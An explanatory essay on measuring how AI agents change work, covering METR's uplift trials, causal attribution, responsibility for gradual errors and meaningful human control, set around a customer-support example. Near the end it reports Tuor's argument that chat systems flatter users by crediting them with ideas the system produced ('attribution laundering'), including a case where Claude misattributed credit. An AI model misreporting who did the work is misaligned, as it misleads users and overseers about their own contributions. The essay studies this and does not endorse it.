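In December the support team settled far more requests at first contact than a year earlier. To find out how much of the rise the agent caused, the company would need a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened with one thing different. Here that is the same year, with the same staff and customers, but no agent. If $Y(1)$ is the share of requests settled with the agent and $Y(0)$ the share without it, the agent's effect is

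$$Y(1) - Y(0).$$

The company can observe what happened with the agent, but not what would have happened without it. It could have estimated the latter by giving the agent to a random half of the staff. The simpler returns policy in June would have affected both halves equally, so it could not explain a difference between them. But a randomised comparison works only if the half without the agent behaves as everyone would have without it, and feedback loops can prevent that.

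### When the comparison group changes too

An ordinary trial relies on the assumption that one person's result doesn't depend on whether somebody else has the agent. Statisticians call such dependence interference. Suppose two clerks each settle 50 requests a week from a shared queue. One of them gets the agent, which marks the requests that are likely to settle, and she takes those. She now settles 60, while her colleague, left with the difficult ones, settles 40. In a trial comparing the two, the agent would appear to add 20 requests a week, even though the clerks together still settle 100.

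Interference can also hide a benefit. If the colleague copies the agent's best replies from the shared mailbox and each clerk settles 60, the trial shows no difference between them even though the total has risen by 20.

Pedreschi and colleagues cite a traffic simulation in which navigation services could lengthen journeys and raise emissions once enough drivers used them. A driver using the app may still arrive sooner than one without it, so comparing the two would miss the harm to both. They also cite an experiment in which Twitter gave some users a personalised feed and others a feed that showed the newest posts first. The personalised feed amplified political messages, especially those of mainstream right-wing parties. But users in both groups read posts by people who may have been writing to suit the ranking system, so the experiment couldn't show what Twitter would have been like without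 that system.

### When earlier use decides later use

Suppose staff turn to the agent mainly when the queue is long. Using it in one week also makes a long queue less likely the next. Over many pairs of weeks, a coin toss decides whether staff use the agent in the first week, and a long queue follows 20% of the weeks with the agent and 80% of the weeks without it. In the second week the staff decide for themselves. They use the agent 90% of the time when the queue is long and 10% of the time when it is short. The number of late replies in the second week is then:

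| Queue at the start of the week | With the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 60 | 80 |
| Short | 20 | 40 |

If staff used the agent in both weeks, they would send 28 late replies on average, compared with 72 if they used it in neither. The agent's full effect is therefore to prevent 44 late replies. Comparing only weeks with equally long queues gives a reduction of 20, which is right for a single week but leaves out the help the agent gave by shortening the queue beforehand. A simple comparison of second weeks finds an average of 56 late replies with the agent and 44 without. The agent seems to cause delays in this comparison because staff use it when they are already behind.

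The queue is a time-varying confounder, a changing condition that affects both the later use of the agent and the outcome. Ignoring it gives the wrong answer, and so does the usual remedy of comparing like with like, because earlier use of the agent also affects the queue. The epidemiologist James Robins worked out a solution in the 1980s for medical treatments that doctors adjust as a patient's condition changes. His formula predicts the conditions that each plan would produce, then averages the results over those conditions:

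$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a_1,a_2)] = \sum_{l} P(l \mid a_1)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid a_1, l, a_2].$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ show whether staff use the agent in each week, and $l$ is the queue length. If staff use the agent in both weeks, the calculation is $0.2 \times 60 + 0.8 \times 20 = 28$.

The formula requires a record of everything that influences both the decision to use the agent and the result. If staff also use the agent more when they are tired, and tired staff reply late, the estimate will be wrong unless somebody has measured tiredness. The data must also include long-queue weeks without the agent, which a team that has used its agent every day for a year does not have.

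Predictive policing has a similar loop. In a simulation by Ensign and colleagues, which Pedreschi and colleagues describe, police officers went each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime, and their reports of crimes discovered there became the data for the next prediction. More officers found more crime in the same districts, until the simulated pattern no longer resembled the historical records. The researchers' remedy was to make further deployment to a district less likely as crimes discovered there entered the data.

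### When people can do less alone

Suppose a person alone produces 40 units of work, an agent alone produces 30, and the two together produce 100. A with-and-without test credits the agent with 60 units, because output would fall by that much without it, and credits the person with 70 for the same reason. These credits add up to 130, although the pair produces only 100. An agent can also change what its users would produce without it, which is the 40 units in this example.

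The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the total without counting anything twice. It imagines the contributors joining one at a time, notes how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. For contributor $i$ among $n$,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(B_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i^{\pi})\right],$$

where $\pi$ is an order of arrival, $B_i^{\pi}$ is the group that arrives before $i$, and $v$ is what a group produces. The agent adds 30 if it arrives first and 60 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 45. The person's is 55.

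A year later, the person is out of practice and produces only 20 alone. Nothing else has changed.

| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | 20 |
| Agent alone | 30 | 30 |
| Both together | 100 | 100 |
| Agent's contribution, with and without | 60 | 80 |
| Agent's Shapley value | 45 | 55 |
| Person's Shapley value | 55 | 45 |

By either method the agent now seems to contribute more, although the pair produces no more than before and the agent is no better. The company would lose 80 units by switching the agent off tomorrow. But it is still 60 units better off than if it had never bought the agent, assuming the person would have stayed in practice. A vendor who quotes 80 as the product's benefit is counting 20 units that the person used to produce unaided.

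The with-and-without figure can also understate an agent's effect. If the agent had taught the person enough to produce 60 alone, the figure would fall to 40, and the agent would look less useful because it had taught well.

The Shapley value requires the output of every possible group, which is easy to list for two contributors. With ten people and agents in all, there are 1,024 groups, including the empty one, and a company will have seen only a few of them at work. The method divides a total among contributors, so it also can't explain why the person now produces 20 when working alone.

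### METR's first trial

METR ran into these problems in its attempts to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes its first trial, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They received $150 an hour, usually recorded their screens, and reported the time they spent.

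Fixing the tasks before the coin toss was important because AI can raise measures such as lines of code or the number of saved changes without anyone getting more done. For example, it can write longer code that does the same thing. Earlier studies of working programmers had found gains of 14–51% in such measures.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Specialists in economics had predicted a 39% cut, and specialists in machine learning had predicted 38%.

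The slowdown applies to experts working on large projects they knew well, using the tools of early 2025, mainly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Much better tools have since replaced the ones they tested. The gap between belief and measurement matters more now, because companies still ask staff how much time AI saves them. A developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without AI, so experience does little to correct the mistake.

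### The trial that developers avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) reported these results alongside the earlier one:

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
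| Returning developers, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero change. METR thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part in METR's study. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made taking part less attractive. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

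An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time unaided. AI saves 60% of the time on four of them and 10% on the other six. The true average saving is

$$\frac{4 \times 60\% + 6 \times 10\%}{10} = 30\%.$$

If the developer withholds the four tasks on which AI helps most, the trial measures an average saving of 10%. The coin toss is still fair, and 10% is correct for the six remaining tasks. If a better model then saves 90% on the four withheld tasks, the average across all ten tasks rises to 42%, but the trial still measures 10%. The trial is therefore least sensitive to progress on the tasks where AI is improving most.

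METR judged that the missing developers and tasks were a minority, which limits the bias. TFD (2026), an outside analyst, tried to estimate the bias from METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks for which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. The estimate rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half the data was missing and resembled the most favourable cases in the sample. TFD described this as a rough exercise that deliberately leaned towards high speed-ups. Still, the missing tasks could be unlike anything in the sample. If the developer who compared 2 hours with AI to 20 hours without it was right, AI would have saved 90% of the time on the tasks he withheld.

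Some developers also couldn't say how long a task had taken. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, then works on something else for the 50 minutes the agent takes to finish. The first task took 10 minutes or an hour, depending on whether the agent's time counts. Counting it can make the developer's tasks add up to more hours than the working day contains, but leaving it out may miss the time the developer loses by switching between tasks.

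Using AI had partly caused the developers' reluctance to work without it, and that reluctance affected the trial meant to measure AI's effects. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. That could reflect a large real speed-up, lost practice, or a dislike of typing code by hand. Developers in the first trial also felt faster when they were slower, which is a reason not to assume the speed-up is large.

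### Other ways to estimate the effect

METR listed six alternatives, including shorter and more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, questionnaires and studies of ordinary use. It had already tried one of them, analysing 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced with Claude Code in January 2026 (METR, 2026). A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI, and METR compared this estimate with the time the staff spent. If a person typed a message during a ten-minute period, METR counted that period once, however many agents were running. This method can miss time spent reading an agent's work.

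Staff seemed to finish their Claude Code tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds because the language model usually gave longer time estimates than people did for the same work, and the transcripts omit everything staff did without the agent. Staff would also never have done some of the work without AI. In a small sample from one employee, such work made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time.

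Epoch AI took a similar approach to 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided, up from 2% a year earlier. Without AI, those engineers would have built less or built something else, so Epoch AI also regards its estimate as an upper bound on the time saved.

How much AI helps depends on which list of tasks is used for the comparison. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time needed for a code change, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight code changes a day. The old list of tasks would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a 33% gain in speed. The new list takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, a 50% gain.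 If the engineer divides the day sensibly, the gain in value lies between these two figures, because some of the extra code changes were worth making only once they took half an hour each.

The range widens as AI gets better at some tasks than at others. In METR's more extreme example, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. For the same engineer on the same day, the gain is 67% on the old tasks, 200% on the new ones, and 124% under METR's assumed formula for value.

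Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers directly how AI had changed the value of their work, as well as their speed. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. METR reviewed seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

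In METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly given either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training models run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had AI, and METR chose the task, so participants could not withhold one. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, and the speed-up is relative to another capable model, not to a person working without AI.

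The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes repeating the comparison for every new model, at an estimated cost of around $10,000 per model for 50 one-hour tasks. It also warns that people's tasks change when a model arrives, and that developers train new models on the kinds of work that are easy to test. Multiplying the successive speed-ups would not give the total benefit of AI, because each would be measured on different tasks and on people with different habits.

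METR also spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible readings. The 80% estimate also raises the problem that the Shapley value addresses. If AI and extra computing power make each other more useful, someone has to choose a rule for dividing the gain they produce together.

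### What better designs can recover

A company can avoid the problem of the two clerks by assigning whole teams to work with or without the agent. The trial would compare a team that settles 100 requests with another that settles 100, and correctly find no gain. It would still miss effects that pass between teams, such as customers who learn from one team how to get a refund and try it on another. It also needs many teams, since ten teams of ten people give much less information than a hundred people who work separately. It doesn't solve the problem of refusal either. METR expects that assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or none would put off more developers than assigning AI task by task does.

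In a staggered introduction, the company draws lots to decide when each team gets the agent, and compares teams that have it with those still waiting. Refusal is less likely because everyone gets the agent eventually. But the comparison ends when the last team starts, perhaps before anyone's skills or the company's hiring have changed. Waiting teams may also prepare for the agent, for example by not replacing a junior who leaves. And if the engineers keep tuning the agent on accepted drafts, a team that starts in October gets a different agent from the one the January team got, partly because of the drafts that team accepted.

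A holdout takes the agent away for a random selection of requests or weeks. In the earlier example, a holdout after a year would show that the person produces 20 units without the agent, so the agent adds 80. A similar team that had never used the agent would produce 40 per person, so by that comparison the agent adds 60. A company needs both comparisons to see that the person has lost 20 units of ability. Regular holdouts would show the loss as it developed, but staff may postpone the hardest requests if they know they will soon have the agent back. A short holdout also can't show whether a skill is lost for good or would return after two weeks of practice.

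When a company can't randomise, it can use Robins's methods to make better use of its records, provided it has kept the right ones. Pedreschi and colleagues complain that existing data on recommenders typically contain people's choices but not the recommendations that preceded them. They ask for data over time that record, for each round of the feedback loop, what the system recommended, how people reacted, and how the operator retrained the system on those reactions. With all three, researchers could study people's influence on the system as well as its influence on them.

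For the support team, this would mean keeping each draft and a record of what the clerk did with it, including how long it was open and what the clerk changed. The engineers would record which drafts went into each round of tuning and which version each round produced. An analyst could then trace the standard lines that staff wrote in spring into July's tuning, and check whether staff reworded more requests afterwards. To use Robins's formula, the analyst would also need the length of the queue before each decision and the requests for which staff chose not to use the agent.

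The engineers could add a small experiment to these logs by hiding the draft for one in twenty requests, chosen at random. Comparing those requests with the rest would show how a draft affects the clerk's reply that day. It wouldn't show how a year of reading drafts had affected the clerk, because the same clerk would answer both kinds of request.

The company would also have to decide what to measure. A team with the agent would beat a team without it on the manager's first-contact target, even if its customers were no happier. The company could reduce this bias by choosing several measures before the agent arrived, including whether the customer ever got the parcel, and applying all of them to both teams.

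## Who is responsible for an outcome that many steps produced

In December a customer tells the support team that a kettle arrived broken. The AI agent drafts a reply that wrongly says damaged parcels don't qualify for a refund, and a clerk sends it after twenty seconds. Suppose the company kept good logs and can trace the mistake back through the year.

| When | Who | What they did | What they knew | What they could have done |
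|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | A junior clerk | Accepted drafts containing the mistake | Little about the refund policy | Looked the policy up |
| July | The engineers | Tuned the agent on accepted drafts | That staff had accepted them, but not how carefully | Tested the agent against the policy |
| October | The manager | Set the first-contact target | That staff would close requests faster | Checked a sample of replies |
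| November | The vendor of the underlying model | Released an update that made replies sound more certain | Nothing about this company's policy | Advised customers to retest their agents |
| December | Another clerk | Sent the refusal | The policy as the drafts described it | Looked the policy up, with sixty requests waiting |

Causal attribution concerns how much each step contributed to the refusal. Moral and legal attribution concern who should answer for it, which the causes alone don't settle. The courier who dropped the parcel was also a cause, since there would have been no refusal if the kettle had been undamaged, but nobody would blame him for the reply. A supervisor who skipped a monthly check of the agent's replies took no action, but she may deserve more blame than anyone in the table if the check was her job.

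Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, sets out the usual conditions for holding a person responsible for an outcome. The person's act or omission must be a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent, and whether it was negligent depends partly on the person's role. For example, a clerk who has never seen the refund policy has a better excuse than the manager who should have shown it to him.

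### The gap, the many hands and the crumple zone

People normally hold a machine's operator responsible if the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines upset this arrangement. In one of his examples, a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lifts would learn in that building. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors, so the delay needn't be a design flaw. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for harms like this, when nobody had enough control over the machine to deserve the blame.

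The refused refund fits this description only partly. The engineers couldn't have predicted every reply, but they could have asked the tuned agent about a damaged parcel and compared its answer with the policy. Matthias rejected human checking as a general solution because people often use such machines where no expert is available or the machine is too fast to follow. The support team had a person checking every draft, but by December that person had learned the policy from the drafts. Matthias attributed the loss of control to the machine's learning, but here much of it came from changes in the staff.

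In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The refund raises the same problem, because five people or groups contributed to it and each can point to the others. The December clerk can say that any colleague would have sent the same reply, which is probably true. Thompson explains that this excuse fails because, if it cleared her, it would also clear each of her colleagues, and nobody would be responsible.

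Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. "The company treated customers badly" doesn't make clear who was responsible, but "nobody tested the July version against the refund policy" points to the engineers and whoever approved the release. Even so, he accepts that an organisation can do more harm than all its members together can fairly be held responsible for.

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the technology. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water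 level, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish argues that attention to the operators hid what other people had done, without claiming that the operators made no mistakes.

The December clerk is in a similar position if the company apologises for "an error by a member of staff". She had more control than the operators, because she could have looked up the correct policy in a few clicks. But the manager had set the target that discouraged her from checking, and the company had let her learn the policy from the agent.

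The refund is mainly a case of many hands, where several people may each deserve some blame and it is hard to work out how much. In a true responsibility gap, it would be unfair to blame anybody. A careless apology would add a crumple zone, where the company puts all the blame on the nearest person.

### Can gradual change leave nobody to blame?

Someone could argue that there is a gap after all, because the change was gradual:

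1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they acted wrongly in contributing to it, or should have foreseen it.
2. Each step towards the refusal was reasonable when somebody took it.
3. Nobody could be expected to foresee what the steps would add up to.
4. So nobody deserves blame for the refusal.

The second premise depends on what counts as reasonable, which changed during the year. Approving a draft in twenty seconds would have looked careless in January but was normal by December. If the company compares each step only with the one before, almost any decline will look reasonable, so it also needs to compare December with January.

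The third premise is true of this refusal but probably false of refusals like it. Thompson argues that to be responsible, an executive needn't have foreseen a subordinate's specific act, only that mistakes of that kind were likely. A company that trains an agent on hurried approvals should expect it to learn some of the approvers' mistakes. The premise would be more plausible for the first company to do this, before anyone had described the problem.

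Even if both premises were true, a company could avoid the same gap next year by giving someone a duty to monitor. Thompson calls this prospective design responsibility. Named overseers watch how the organisation works and change it or recommend changes, and if they neglect this, it is clear who is to blame. Overseers need to be both independent and well informed, which can be difficult because the people who know most about a team are often friends with its members. Thompson admits that the solution also involves more people in the outcome, and it can't retroactively give anyone a duty that nobody had last year.

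Another answer is to assign responsibility by role. The manager could be required to explain every reply the team sends, whoever wrote it, and to correct any mistakes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also assigns responsibility by role. According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), AI providers must allocate responsibility in advance for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people in these roles enough money, staff, information and computing power. Without those resources, people can be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

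The company can also be responsible as a whole. Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can be a moral agent, but Thompson points out that a court can fine one without settling the question. He objects to blaming only the organisation, because that treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent. Collective responsibility may be enough for the customer, because the company can pay for the kettle without working out which employee was most at fault.

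Liability without fault separates payment from blame. Whoever sells or runs a product pays for certain harms even if they took all reasonable care. This compensates the victim and gives the company a reason to prevent future harm. But being liable doesn't mean anyone did wrong, so it doesn't settle who is morally responsible.

### Putting a number on responsibility

Computer scientists have tried to define causes and blame precisely. The simplest test for a cause, whether the outcome would have happened without it, fails when several people do the same thing. Suppose the engineers' software keeps a rule in the agent if at least six of the ten staff have accepted drafts that use it, and all ten accept drafts that use the mistaken rule. If any one of them had refused, the rule would still have stayed, so by this test none of the ten was a cause.

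Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl addressed this with a model that has a variable for each relevant event and an equation for how each depends on the others. Roughly, an event is an actual cause if it and the outcome both happened, and changing the event would change the outcome when the other variables are fixed in some permitted way. The cause must also contain nothing superfluous. If four colleagues had rejected the rule, the clerk's decision would have determined the outcome, so her acceptance was a cause.

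In 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this into a degree of responsibility,

$$r = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this person. Here $k = 4$, so each of the ten has a degree of $1/5$. If only six had accepted, each would have a degree of 1. The degrees aren't shares of a total, unlike Shapley values. They measure how close each person came to deciding the outcome alone.

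Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear:

$$b = \sum_{s} \Pr(s)\, r(s).$$

The sum runs over the situations $s$ that the person thought possible before acting. If the clerk knew that everyone else was accepting the rule and saw a 5% chance that it was wrong, her blame is $0.05 \times 1/5 = 0.01$. Chockler and Halpern also allow blame to be calculated from the probability she should have assigned. If a competent clerk would have put it at 50%, her blame is 0.1. The formula doesn't determine which probability to use, because that depends on what her job required her to know.

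Stelios Triantafyllou, Adish Singla and Goran Radanovic (2021) extended such methods to groups whose members make decisions over many steps. They divided the difference between how well a group did and how well it could have done among its members. They found that the Shapley value doesn't always reduce a member's blame when that member chooses a better policy, and that another standard method can assign too much blame overall. Their own method avoids both problems but leaves some of the loss unassigned. So even with complete information, someone must choose which kind of unfairness to accept.

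All these methods need a list of the relevant events, the equations that connect them, and the alternatives open to each person. Gradual change makes the equations and alternatives harder to specify. If the December clerk's alternative is to read the draft more carefully, she bears no responsibility, because she had learned the same mistake and would still have approved it. If her alternative is to look up the policy, her degree of responsibility is 1, because that alone would have prevented the refusal. An analyst could model the whole year, but would then need an equation for how months of reading drafts change a clerk, which nobody has measured.

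### Finding the step that went wrong

A more limited version of the problem arises when a team of AI agents fails at a task and developers want to know which agent to fix. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it and the steps after it would turn failure into success. If a failure has several decisive mistakes, they select the earliest.

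Three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures and were unsure about 15–30% of their first answers. The researchers then tested whether language models could find the mistake by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving it. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent that made the mistake and 14.2% for identifying the step where it happened.

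Accuracy has improved since. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy in identifying the agent and 50.0% in identifying the step, after filtering out irrelevant parts of the log. In October, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still found that all methods were markedly worse at identifying the step than the agent. Some of the more structured methods also got worse at identifying the agent as logs got longer. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) tests causes more directly by running a step again and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts. This works for software, but a company can't rerun the steps its staff took.

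Choosing the earliest decisive mistake makes sense for debugging, because fixing an early step may prevent later ones from going wrong, but it would be an unfair way to assign blame. In the refund case, it would select the junior's first faulty approval in spring, since the model assumes that everyone afterwards would have acted correctly. The engineers who failed to test the agent and the manager who never checked a reply would receive no blame.

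People may not remember their own part well enough to correct a mistaken account of who did what. *Dead Cognitions* (Tuor, 2026) argues that chat systems do much of the thinking and then credit the user, with phrases such as "building on your insight", which Tuor calls attribution laundering. He thinks training on people's preferences encourages it, as it does other flattery. Users then overrate their own contribution and become worse at noticing that they do.

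The essay presents an argument and no new data. Tuor wrote it with Claude and coloured the text to show whose ideas were whose. His published prompts provide a small example of misattribution. Claude had credited him with finding a gap in the literature that Claude had found, and had failed to credit him with the idea of the colours. He remained unsure where to draw the line between his ideas and Claude's. If he is right about users in general, a clerk may sincerely tell an investigation that a refusal was her own decision when the agent had made nearly all of it.

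### The revised Product Liability Directive

The customer with the broken kettle can normally claim against the shop under contract or consumer law, and the shop can't avoid liability by blaming its software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after its website's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares.

The EU's main new law on liability without fault, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), would probably not help her. It covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise notes that companies selling agents under their own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money an agent loses.

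Suppose instead that the agent works for a photo-storage company and deletes a customer's family pictures, and that restoring them costs money. The directive would then apply in several ways:

- **Software:** AI systems are products, even if customers reach them through the cloud, and their developers are manufacturers. The exception is free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.
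- **Updates:** A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from an update under its control, or from the lack of one needed for safety. It keeps control for as long as it can supply updates.
- **Continued learning:** Courts must consider a product's ability to go on learning. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, add that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and the behaviour causes harm.
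- **Proof:** The customer must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must presume it unless the defendant proves otherwise. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works. If the defendant withholds relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes a defect.

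When it comes to payment, these rules close much of Matthias's gap, because a manufacturer can no longer use the unpredictability of its own learning system as a defence. They also give some protection against crumple zones, because a clerk's careless approval would not reduce the vendor's liability to the customer. If several companies are liable, the customer can claim the full amount from any of them. But a manufacturer still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Countries may drop this defence under certain conditions, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

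Responsibility could still be unclear when a company gradually tunes an agent without the vendor's consent. Under the directive, the company becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product, which generally means changing its performance or purpose in a way that increases the risk and that the original risk assessment didn't foresee. Ten small rounds of tuning might together do this even if no single round did. Under the recitals, continuous learning can produce a substantial modification, but courts will have to decide when a series of small changes amounts to one.

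The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May changed from 9 December. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December to change their own laws, and a directive generally binds private companies only through those laws. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

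The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. A leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but it doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation.

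## Keeping people in charge of gradual change

In the support team's first year with the agent, a clerk approved every reply before it was sent. The manager chose the target, and the engineers chose the drafts they tuned the agent on. People were formally in charge throughout, but by December the clerks had learned the refund policy from the agent, and some may have come to think that a good reply was one that closed the request.

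To be in charge of a gradual change, people have to be able to notice it, judge it by a standard that the change hasn't altered, and undo it without more difficulty or loss than they can bear. The usual kind of control over a tool, being able to make it do what one wants, isn't enough when the tool also affects what people want and what they can do without it. The company could still have undone a lot in December, but nobody there was in a good position to notice what had gone wrong.

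### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep control over the use of force, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed account of what this required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions, which they also meant to apply to civilian systems such as self-driving cars:

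- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who properly understands it and their own responsibility for it.

Having a person "in the loop" does not by itself meet either condition. The person may be able to influence only the less important steps, lack information, or just press a button whenever a light comes on.

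Tracking depends on what the system would do if things were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe image software that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave the right answers only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The support team's refusals have the same fault, because they no longer depend on the company's policy. The December clerk did approve the refusal, but she knew the policy only from the drafts and would have approved it whether or not the policy allowed the refund. If the policy had happened to forbid refunds for damaged parcels, her reply would have been right by luck.

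Changing goals cause a different problem. The tracking condition requires only that a system track relevant human reasons, and people can disagree about which reasons are relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control may still pursue bad aims. If the staff now care mainly about closing requests, an agent that helps them do so tracks their current reasons very well, but not the reasons they had in January.

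These conditions draw on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which does take into account where a person's way of deciding came from. The theory excludes decisions that result from manipulation, indoctrination or strong nudging, because the way of deciding is not the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this requirement into tracing, which mainly concerns whether somebody understands the system. An account of control over slow change would also need to cover whether the system produced the reasons it now responds to.

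Tracing can lead back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but he is responsible for having chosen to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same idea to pilots whose aircraft can automatically steer away from a collision. Before a flight, a pilot should check, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to. If he skips the check and the system later prevents him from avoiding an accident, his responsibility traces back to the skipped check. Designers should make such checks possible.

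A check before deployment is less useful when the system keeps changing afterward. The support agent changed with each round of tuning, and so did the clerks who used it. By December the engineers didn't know how carelessly the clerks had accepted drafts, and the clerks may not have known that the engineers were training the agent on those drafts. One person who understood the whole process would have been enough to keep people in charge, but the company no longer had one, even though it could name the clerk who approved each reply.

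### Measures for each part of the loop

No single safeguard covers the whole process, because each acts on a different part of it.

| Measure | What it acts on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on review load | The approval of each result | Fewer results per reviewer |
| Regular work without the agent | Staff's skills | Slower work at those times |
| Review of targets by outsiders | What counts as success | Time spent by people who know the work less well |
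| Inspectable memory | What the agent keeps between tasks | Time to read and prune it |
| Staged and reversible deployment | The spread of a new version, and dependence on it | Delay, and the upkeep of the old arrangement |
| Tests with parties who adapt | The difference between a trial and real use | Weeks of work by paid testers |

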